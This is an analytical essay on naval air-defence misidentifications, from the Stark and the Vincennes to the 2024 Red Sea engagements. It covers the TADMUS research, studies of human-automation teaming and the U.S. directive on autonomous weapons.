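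Carlson blamed the shootdown partly on temperament, writing of the Vincennes that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit", as the Los Angeles Times reported. Restraint cannot be the whole answer, because the Stark's crew showed the most of the three crews, and their trust that an approaching aircraft was harmless led to 37 deaths. The same trust led to a correct judgment on the Sides.

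The crew of the Vincennes also checked the aircraft's identity, so checking does not neatly separate the cruiser from the Sides. The identification supervisor looked in the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the darkness of the CIC and a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, as well as to the flight's late departure. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, which was correct, but he still reported an F-14. The crew made useful checks but did not change the label in response to the results. On the Sides, the operators who had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner also failed to change their captain's belief that it was an F-14.

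A serious objection to giving the Sides much credit is that its crew were lucky. A captain who ignored every Iranian aircraft would have been right on 3 July and on nearly every other day that summer. An F-14 pilot who climbed with his radar off and carried a Maverick would also have passed Carlson's tests as harmless. The U.S. Naval Institute's account says that the track "had not behaved like a combat aircraft", but a clever attacker would have tried to avoid behaving like one.

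The outcome on 3 July is therefore poor evidence for Carlson's judgment. A better comparison is what each crew could have done if it had misjudged the aircraft. If the aircraft near the Sides had turned to attack, the frigate's crew would have had more than two minutes to respond, with a fire-control radar already locked on. The Stark's crew had almost as long between the Mirage's turn towards the ship and the first launch, but had no fire-control radar on the aircraft and nobody at the weapons console.

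## Can training and displays change how a crew reads a radar track?

Navy experiments suggest that training and displays can change how a crew reads a radar track, at least in a simulator. When experienced officers had a display of each aircraft's past movements, they picked out the important aircraft sooner and defended their ship more reliably against imminent threats. Teams that had practised passing on information unasked scored better than teams that had not. But the experiments were small, and the main display study did not report how many harmless aircraft crews shot down, the mistake that had prompted the research.

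### Nine years of TADMUS

The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme began around 1990. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, trace it to the Vincennes shootdown and to a congressional investigation that identified emotional stress as a possible factor. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, also mentions the Stark. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored the work at first, and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) later. Navy researchers in San Diego worked mainly on displays, and those in Orlando on training. In June 1999, Johnston, Paris and Smith described the plans for the programme's last experiment in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System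 and Training*.

The programme had five tasks: to define and measure the critical decisions, to find out how stress affects them, and to develop principles for decision aids, for training and for displays. According to Green, earlier programmes had concentrated on giving commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. Faster processing would have done little to help the crew of the Vincennes, because the ship's computer already had the right altitude.

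### Mistakes without an enemy

Most of the team experiments used a network of six personal computers that reproduced the main consoles of an Aegis CIC and ran scenarios set in the Gulf. It had seats for the captain, the TAO, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor. It had no seat for an officer like Golf Whiskey, who passed the false report of a descent to Captain Rogers.

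Morrison and colleagues report that in early tests with ordinary displays, experienced officers recalled track 7003 as track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft through the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. Nobody in the simulator was in danger, so these mistakes can happen without extreme fear. That makes the investigators' account of the Vincennes more plausible. However, the paper gives no error rates, and researchers who had studied the Vincennes were likely to notice when an officer confused a climb with a descent.

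An earlier analysis of how captains and TAOs reached their judgments found that in 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was happening, they matched what they saw to situations they already knew. In 12 per cent they built a new explanation to fit the facts. Matching is fast and usually works for an expert, but an officer who has matched an aircraft to the wrong pattern has little reason to build a new explanation.

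### A display that keeps the history

Morrison and colleagues designed a display for the captain and the TAO that would support both ways of thinking. They decided that it should not filter the data heavily or make decisions for the officers. Its main parts were these:

- The track profile is a side view that plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. It replays the aircraft's path each time an officer selects it, and shows the reach of the aircraft's weapons and of the ship's own.
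- The track summary gives the current figures, with an arrow that shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending.
- The response manager is a chart of the planned actions, the best time for each, and the ones the crew has already taken.
- The basis for assessment lists the evidence for and against the current judgment, what is unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept it. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, he may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon.

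A row of buttons along the bottom showed the most urgent tracks in order, so that an officer fixated on one would notice when the order changed.

Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of this display. Each team ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display beside its usual equipment and two without it, in an order that varied between teams. At set moments the researchers asked the officers which aircraft mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, the teams named significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious.

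The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the display. The Stark's crew failed to take such action. The result is weaker evidence about the Vincennes, because a crew can defend itself more often either by recognising threats better or by becoming quicker to treat any aircraft as a threat. A count of neutral aircraft engaged would have shown which had happened. The earlier agreement with the experts points to better recognition, as does the finding that the teams did not issue more warnings or illuminate more aircraft with the display.

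That last result is hard to interpret. Some of the Navy's experts argued that warnings and illumination can be provocative, so a captain with a good picture of the situation might rightly hold them back. If so, either a rise or a fall in warnings could have counted as success. Their argument also fits poorly with the case of the Stark, where an early radio call would have done no harm.

The teams talked less when they used the display, exchanging less sensor data by voice and having less need to clarify an aircraft's speed, altitude or transponder reply. On the Vincennes, the false altitudes reached Rogers by voice, so a captain who could see the altitude himself would have depended less on the coordinator. The statistical support is modest. The test on spoken sensor data gave a t value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the usual threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom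 implies 16 pairs of runs, although only eight teams took part. With one pair per team, the threshold would have been 2.36.

Officers rated the display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness on average, and observers found them looking at it in 66 per cent of one-minute checks. They looked mostly at the upper half, which held the track summary, the profile and the response manager. The list of evidence for and against, the part aimed most directly at scenario fulfilment, was outside this area, although officers rated it highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. The researchers could not measure the effect of any single part, so nobody knows whether the list would have changed the mind of an officer who had already decided.

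### Saying the assessment aloud

The training experiments dealt with how people share information. The best documented is Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT). Its designers distinguished explicit coordination, in which one sailor asks and another answers, from implicit coordination, in which sailors know one another's jobs well enough to send what is needed before anyone asks. The designers expected good teams to switch to implicit coordination under heavy load, when there is no time for questions.

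A team needs a common picture of the situation. In one version of the training, the tactical action officer (TAO) therefore had to state his assessment every three minutes, so the others needed to speak up only about what differed from it.

Green took part in the experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School and analysed its data. Six teams of five, nearly all of them officers, each ran a high-stress and a low-stress scenario before training and again afterwards. Two teams received no significant training, two learned to recognise stress and adapt to it, and two learned the same and also used the three-minute reports. Observers rated each run on scales from one to seven. The trained teams' average scores rose, while the untrained teams' scores hardly changed. The effect of training was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the level of stress made no clear difference.

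The p-value overstates the strength of this result. The analysis used 24 scores, the number that six teams produce in two runs with two observers each, so it seems to have counted two observers' scores for the same run as separate evidence. There were only two teams in each group. Johnston and colleagues later wrote that getting observers to agree on this performance index had been a major challenge.

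Two further reports, both by people who developed the training, also found that it improved performance. Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, describes the wider experiment with sixty officers, which would make twelve teams, and found the greatest improvement under high stress. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, found that trained teams performed better than they had earlier and better than a control group.

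Another method, Team Dimensional Training, taught crews to correct themselves. Sailors watched a ten-minute video and spent twenty minutes learning to spot good and bad teamwork. After a simulated battle, they had to recall specific moments when they had done well or badly at sharing information, backing one another up, communicating or taking the initiative. An instructor led the first review and the team's captain the second.

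Johnston and colleagues planned to combine this training with the display in the programme's final experiment. Eight teams of six would use the display after about five and a half hours of training, and eight would use only the ordinary simulator. The trained teams would attend for two days and the others for one, so a difference between the groups could come from the display, the training or the extra day. However, five more teams had tried the display alone in 1998 while the researchers refined the procedure. Only four teams had finished the experiment when the paper appeared.

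### Which failures would they have reached?

| Failure in 1987 or 1988 | TADMUS measure aimed at it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: the large screen showed no altitude trend | Arrow and track profile | Teams asked less about speed and altitude; nobody measured the arrow alone |
| Vincennes: nobody checked the reported descent | Captain and TAO both see the altitude history | Officers looked at the display in two-thirds of checks |
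| Vincennes: contrary evidence did not remove the F-14 label | List of evidence for and against | Officers' ratings only |
| Sides: operators' correct finding did not reach the captain | Regular spoken assessments; reporting of differences | Higher scores for trained teams |
| Stark: nobody acted when the Mirage came within missile range | Track profile with weapon ranges; response manager | More defensive actions in time |
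| Stark: the ship's heading limited its gun | Small plan of the ship's heading and the blind arcs of its weapons | No separate result |
| Stark: empty consoles and a faulty gun | None | None |

The Vincennes is the strongest case for the display, because an arrow would have shown Golf Whiskey that the aircraft was climbing without his having to remember its previous altitude. He would still have had to look, though, and the officers in the simulator had more reason to look than he did, because they had just learned to use a new display and knew that observers were watching.

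The evidence list might also have helped the crew correct the false military code. A list built from the automatic Aegis data would have shown the civil code and the climb as evidence against an F-14. If the crew could have entered their own findings, the list would also have shown the false code.

On the Sides, the spoken assessment would have mattered more than the display, because the meaning of the airliner's code was on a list at one console. If Lieutenant Thomas had told the whole CIC every three minutes what he thought track 4131 was, at least one report would have come in the four minutes between the Vincennes's F-14 announcement and the launch. The two men who thought it was a haj flight would have heard that their officers disagreed, and they would have been trained to speak up.

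The same practice can also mislead a crew, because a TAO who announces an F-14 every three minutes is telling everyone what to expect to see. The coordinator on the Vincennes already believed the track was an F-14. The instruction to report differences guards against this only if a junior sailor is willing to contradict an officer. Green, Serfaty and Entin report no measure of how often a lone correct dissenter changed a team's mind.

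For the Stark, a profile with weapon ranges would have shown the Mirage coming within reach of the ship at about 2104, a minute before it turned. This could have corrected Moncrief, who had been judging the danger by how near the aircraft would pass. But he also needed to believe that an Iraqi pilot might fire, and simulators are poor at testing that belief. The TADMUS teams had full crews, fresh briefings and crowded scenarios lasting perhaps half an hour, and they knew that something would happen. The Stark's crew had seen weeks of harmless flights, and real watches are often like that. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of sonar operators, notes that they may inspect entire datasets without encountering a threat.

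### What reached the fleet

Team training probably reached ships more directly than the display did. Johnston and colleagues report that a separate programme refined Team Dimensional Training for instructors aboard ship. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain that smaller budgets and crews and more overseas operations had increased the emphasis on training at sea. They also describe work towards a single trainer based on the programme.

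ONR later made much stronger claims, writing that TADMUS had "revolutionized Navy team training" and that its display ideas had "fundamentally changed" the command systems on deployed ships. ONR had paid for the research, and these claims would need support from figures gathered on ships at sea. The display work did continue, and Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* drew on a later series of studies to model how naval officers judge air threats and to propose guidelines for showing those judgments on screen.

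### When a machine proposes the label

In the TADMUS experiments, people read the data and chose the label themselves. In many newer experiments, a machine makes the first identification. In the simulation used by *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), drones find and identify missile sites, and the human commander can step in when they take more than 30 seconds. The commander therefore has to recognize when the machine is wrong.

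In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

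The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, a cadet had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, against 18.2 per cent for a member of the public. The headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower, apparently because they include cases in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in skill, since the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and the public 52 per cent, but adjusting for this statistically did not remove the gap in switching.

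They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure is doubtful. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, which makes roughly 520 cases in all. The percentage is based on 516 cases, so it seems to include cadets whose own answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting good advice.

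Another of their results resembles Commander Carlson's deference to the better-equipped cruiser. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way to find out. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' greater trust in it as well judged, which it would be in ordinary life but was not in this experiment.

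The study uses the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting correct automated advice, and says that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had no such advice to reject. The experiment also tests only mistakes people make by following automated advice. It leaves out mistakes of omission, in which people fail to act because no machine has alerted them. The Stark's crew, whose missile alarm was silenced, are closer to that case.

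Automation can also decide which tracks a busy person should look at. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, simulated a radar screen on which every object was hostile or harmless. The software estimated the probability p that each object was hostile, then classified it or passed it to a person. The experiment charged 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. The expected costs of the two choices are

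software: the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p)

person: 8(1 − p) × F + 12p × (1 − D)

where F is the person's false-alarm rate and D the share of hostile objects that the person detects, both of which get worse as the number of objects grows. The software passes on the objects for which a person would save the most. Someone who followed the experiment's instructions perfectly would have F = 0.046 and D = 0.87. At p = 0.4 the software's cost is 4.8 and the person's about 0.8, so the person should take the object. At p = 0.02 the costs are 0.24 and 0.39, so the software should keep it.

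In a test with 14 volunteers, total costs were significantly lower with this method than with one that fixed the number of objects in advance and chose them without using the data. But the software gives a person only the objects it is unsure about, so the person may never see one it has confidently misjudged. That weakness matters for a case like Flight 655. The costs would also need to be very different if a false alarm could kill 290 people.

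Workload had a large effect. A person needed about 12 seconds per object, so ten objects filled a two-minute round. With more than ten, some went unclassified and the system entered a guess for them. In the first experiment, which measured how people's accuracy fell with load, Kaza and colleagues excluded 10 of the 28 volunteers for finishing less than 55 per cent of their tasks. If those volunteers were overwhelmed, the remaining results overstate how well people perform under pressure.

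## What lessons have been drawn for supervised weapons, and do later engagements support them?

Writers on military automation have long used the Vincennes, and less often the Stark, to argue about how well people can supervise software that sorts radar contacts or fires a gun. Fighting in the Red Sea in 2024 gave them new evidence: a close escape, a failed shot at a friendly drone, and an American jet shot down by an American cruiser.

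### Rochlin, Hawley and Scharre

Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley scholar who studied how organisations run dangerous technology, argued in *Trapped in the Net* (1997) that computers take over the routine work through which people acquire and keep their skills. Operators are left to watch a screen and step in when something goes wrong, which is when they need those skills most. Navy crews say an officer "has the bubble" when he holds the sensors, the weapons and the state of the fight together in one mental picture. Rochlin thought an officer who loses this picture under pressure may be unable to rebuild it in time. He was therefore dissatisfied with the verdict that the Vincennes's equipment had worked and its people had erred, and saw the crew and equipment as a single system that had failed.

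Much of what happened on the Vincennes fits this account, since Captain Rogers was working from other people's conclusions. But the Stark's crew lost track of their situation with much less automation, some of which was broken or switched off.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, based his doubts about supervised weapons on the Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 and killed three airmen. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. Their attention drifts during long quiet periods, and when an emergency comes they have a minute or less to understand it. He thought the Army had made this worse by trusting the automation too much and by training crews in routine drills that did not teach them to judge when the machine was wrong. He did not think that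 putting a person at the console was enough to make an automatic weapon safe.

Hawley's account fits the Stark better than the Vincennes. The Stark's watch was quiet, and after weeks of harmless flights the crew expected another. The Vincennes's crew was overloaded during a gun battle. But neither crew was supervising a weapon that was about to fire by itself, so the two cases support Hawley's claims about human attention more than his claims about automatic weapons.

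Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), he argued that a good deal depends on how a military service trains its people to use automation, and he contrasted Patriot with Aegis. Aegis crews write "doctrine statements" in advance, defining which contacts the system should treat as threats and how far it may go in engaging them. At the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever matches the statements unless someone stops it. Crews test and practise with the statements, and the captain decides when to activate them. Scharre thought Aegis therefore carried out intentions that people had thought through, whereas Patriot crews had deferred to the machine. He presented the Vincennes shootdown as a disaster from which the Navy had learned.

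Scharre wrote about the Navy's institutions, so how Aegis crews acted in later fighting can support or weaken his argument. The Vincennes's automatic functions did little harm in 1988, since people labelled the airliner and fired the missiles.

### How much time a missile leaves

Advocates of automatic defence usually start with the Stark, whose crew learned of the missiles too late to stop them. They add that missiles have become faster since 1987 and that an attacker can send several at once.

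Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The detection distance in nautical miles is about 1.23 × (√a + √m), where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in feet. For an antenna at 50 feet and a missile at 15 feet, that is 1.23 × (7.1 + 3.9), or about 13.5 miles. The crew would have about a minute and a half before a missile as fast as an Exocet arrived, and half a minute for one three times as fast. At the 12 seconds per object that Kaza and colleagues measured, one person could judge seven contacts in a minute and a half and two in half a minute.

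An alert crew can do a lot in a minute and a half if it has already turned the ship and armed its decoys, but half a minute leaves very little time for discussion. The argument from speed is therefore strong for a fast missile or a group of missiles. It is much weaker for an aircraft, which a ship can usually detect minutes before it arrives. Speed also explains less about the Stark than it seems to. The missiles' speed made the crew's late response fatal, but the crew was late despite having an hour's warning of the Mirage.

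Speed also limits what a human supervisor can do. A Phalanx gun can reach about three miles, a distance an Exocet covers in about 20 seconds. In that time a sailor can press "hold fire" but has almost no chance to find out what the object is. The important human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses whether to put the gun in automatic. That choice depends on what the captain expects, so a ship with an automatic weapon still needs a good posture.

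### What American policy exempts

American policy accepts speed as a reason to automate the defence of ships. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two. A summer 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with human-in-the-loop control and the operator-supervised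 category with human-on-the-loop supervision.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend "platforms with onboard personnel" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but only for local defence and only against "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A Phalanx in automatic on a frigate, aimed at an incoming missile, meets all these conditions. A long-range missile fired automatically at an aircraft 20 miles away is a less clear fit, because the exemption gives no distance for "local" and an aircraft is equipment with people inside it.

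The exemption removes only the senior review. Designers of exempt weapons must still allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must go through realistic testing. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. Its displays must show the system's status, make clear which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Officials must also record, before development and again before fielding, why they think the exemption applies.

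The directive's term "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the American delegation to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the circumstances. The term would have been little help to a captain in the Gulf in 1987 deciding whether to leave the Phalanx in stand-by on a particular evening. The directive governs how the military designs, approves and fields weapons, and leaves such settings to the ship.

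According to Just Security, the drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same hardware can therefore belong to either category, depending on how people choose to run it, as sailors had done with the Phalanx for decades.

### Three engagements in the Red Sea

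In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea and then the warships protecting them.

| Ship and date | Weapon and setting | Who decided to fire | Time available | What best explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Gravely, January 2024 | Phalanx; no official has published the setting | The gun's computer if it was in automatic, an operator if it was in manual | Seconds | A working gun, ready for use |
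| Hessen, February 2024 | Anti-aircraft missiles, apparently on human orders | The ship's crew | Probably minutes, against a slow drone | Poor coordination between allies; a radar fault prevented a hit |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Standard missiles, fired on the captain's decision | The captain | About a minute between the two jets he fired on | Poor preparation and teamwork, made worse by faulty identification equipment |

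The Gravely's engagement on 30 January 2024 best supports the argument from speed. The Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and U.S. Central Command announced only that the Gravely had shot it down without damage or injury. Unnamed officials then told reporters that the missile had come within about a mile before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At the speed of an Exocet, it would have been six or seven seconds from hitting the ship.

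The Gravely faced roughly the same situation as the Stark, with a better result. A gun in automatic could have produced that result without a final order. An operator in manual could also have done so if he was at his panel. In either case, the crew needed to have the gun powered, working and able to bear on the missile. The Stark's crew had not powered its gun in time. The Gravely's crew had an obvious reason to have its gun powered, since the Houthis had been attacking ships for more than two months.

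A destroyer's longer-range missiles should normally stop an incoming missile before it gets as close as this one did. The officials' account does not show whether the crew fired them and missed or saw the incoming missile too late. Only the second explanation would support the claim that people are too slow.

### The Hessen and the unclaimed drone

In late February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just joined a European Union mission to protect shipping, fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site, published a report that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar had malfunctioned. The German defence ministry acknowledged the incident. According to German press reports at the time, the crew could not identify the drone and had asked allied forces whether it was theirs, but nobody had claimed it.

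If those reports are right, people decided to fire after checking, and lack of time was not the main problem. A Reaper is a propeller aircraft that cruises at around 200 knots, so it would take six minutes to fly 20 miles, much longer than a cruise missile.

The crew seem to have asked again, as Commander Carlson later wished he had done on the Sides. Asking did not help because only the people flying the drone could have answered, and the question did not reach them, as the European mission was operating alongside separate American operations. The crew's readiness to fire was understandable, since the same ship shot down two Houthi drones the following evening, according to the German military. Better displays or more vigilant operators would have done little to identify an aircraft that its owners had not declared.

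The radar failure also kept the ship from destroying an allied aircraft, though nobody would have died because the Reaper carries no crew. Because the aircraft survived, a navy that counted only its losses would learn nothing from this case.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, was the air-defence command ship for the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed account of the Navy's investigation. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, an American F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the carrier to land. The Houthis had just attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for one of the cruise missiles and fired a Standard missile at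 it. The two aviators watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit.

A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then a second missile heading toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

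The investigators treated the shooting as the captain's decision. Whatever Aegis was doing automatically that night, these were human-in-the-loop engagements, as on the Vincennes. The Gettysburg engaged the two jets a minute apart, which was long enough for somebody to notice a mistake. Some people did call for the ship to cease fire, but the investigators found that its crew ignored those calls or did not hear them.

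#### The equipment

The IFF system on USS Gettysburg was not working. According to The War Zone, it would otherwise have identified the jets correctly. The crew on duty did not know it was down, although several sailors told the investigators that it failed frequently. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* cites an account of the report in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If the breakdowns came at random, the chance of at least one in any given hour was about 37% (1 − e^(−11/24) ≈ 0.37).

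A crew that doesn't know its IFF has failed can draw the wrong conclusion from silence. Suppose a working system misses a friendly jet's reply once in a hundred times. A missile never replies, so silence is a hundred times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the system is down, it receives no reply from either, so silence doesn't help the crew tell them apart. On the Vincennes, an operator misread a reply that came from another aircraft, while on the Gettysburg the reply was missing. Both crews treated faulty evidence as information about the aircraft they were tracking.

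Other aids were weak that night. Link 16, the successor to Link 11, had been dropping out for weeks. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land and had restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead also had trouble with its radar.

#### The preparation

The investigators also found failures in how the ship had prepared. The Gettysburg had spent seven days with the carrier group in the 45 days before the incident. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the incident and took no part in planning the American strike on Yemen that preceded the Houthi attack. The Navy's summary, reprinted by the naval news site SeaWaves, lists as contributing causes too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Navy uses that term for a crew member challenging a superior's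 mistake and persisting until it is corrected. Lieutenant Montford's single remark to Captain Rogers fell short of that. Some of the training in the TADMUS experiments had aimed at the same weakness.

A Navy officer told reporters that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". If many crews had the same fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, the fault alone does not explain the shootdown. Unlike the others, the Gettysburg had missed most of its group's recent operations. This comparison has a weakness similar to that of the one between the Stark and the Coontz. Few of the 30 ships would have been next to a carrier while its jets returned during an attack, and the Gettysburg's IFF may have failed more often than theirs.

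Even so, poor preparation seems the better explanation, with the equipment as an important contributor. The investigators found deficiencies in both, held the captain responsible, and concluded that he could have understood and mitigated the problems with his equipment and crew. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and introduced 15 training initiatives, which suggests that its leaders also blamed both.

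#### How the three writers' views hold up

Rochlin comes closest to describing the captain's state of mind. The investigators wrote that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it", which the crews Rochlin studied would have called losing the bubble. Rochlin would also have expected trouble from a system whose parts failed without the operators noticing. But he was writing about how complex systems affect people in general, so his account does not explain why this crew failed when others with the same system did not.

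Hawley's worry about boredom fits the Gettysburg case poorly, because the strike group had been in the Red Sea for a week, it was under attack, and the response had come earlier than the crew expected. Hawley's criticism of training is more relevant, since the investigators found that the watch lacked proficiency both on the ship and across the force.

The Gettysburg's Aegis crew made the kind of mistake that Scharre thought Aegis training guarded against, 36 years after the Vincennes. This is evidence against the idea that the Navy learned its lesson for good. But the crew had skipped procedures and lacked practice with the group, which fits his broader claim that safety with these weapons comes from practice and procedure. He had also argued chiefly about the risks of letting a system fire by itself, and on the Gettysburg a person gave the order.

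The argument from speed partly applied that night, because a crew that believes a cruise missile is inbound has to hurry. But an automatic mode would not necessarily have helped. It would have fired sooner if it had used the same wrong identification. If it had used the jet's speed and position instead, it might have held fire, depending on what the crew had written into its doctrine statements.

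#### Two standards for judging a captain

The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than it had judged Rogers. Admiral Crowe had defended Rogers on the basis of what Rogers believed. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. The War Zone quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", while the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the wording as "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025.

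The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. The information available on Rogers's ship included the correct altitude and a civil transponder code, so his decision would have been hard to defend under the later standard. That standard gives a captain a stronger reason to find out what his team knows and whether his equipment is working, which is where both crews went wrong, but it may be unfair to a captain who has only a minute to ask.

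Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the inquiry, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units so they could use it to change their practices. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, together with those on three other mishaps from the same deployment. The other mishaps were a collision and the loss of two more jets, neither to friendly fire. No public inquiry of comparable detail seems to cover a naval engagement since then.

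### The revision of 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording on the defence of crewed ships still seems to apply.

Friendly fire was among the first objections. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that such incidents could lead to American forces losing access to foreign bases and airspace, and that adversaries might therefore try to trigger friendly fire by manipulating hastily fielded systems. His first question was how the new directive would protect American service members from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and machine-generated targeting recommendations.

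He was right to include the last two. The directive reserves its most demanding review for weapons that choose their own targets, but on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg people chose the targets after accepting a wrong identification. Just Security similarly argues that AI is already automating or advising on steps before anyone fires, and that definitions centred on the weapon may miss this use of AI. A missile that waits for a captain's order would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review, however poor the identification he relied on.

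The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text proposing another remedy, a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that covered systems work as expected against an adapting enemy, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

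A record of near misses could capture events that loss figures leave out, such as the missile that passed behind the second Super Hornet. Whether it included that one would depend on which systems the final law covered, since a person had ordered the shot. The record would also depend on crews reporting faults. The Stark's crew had not reported their faulty Phalanx, and information about the Gettysburg's failing IFF did not properly reach higher command.
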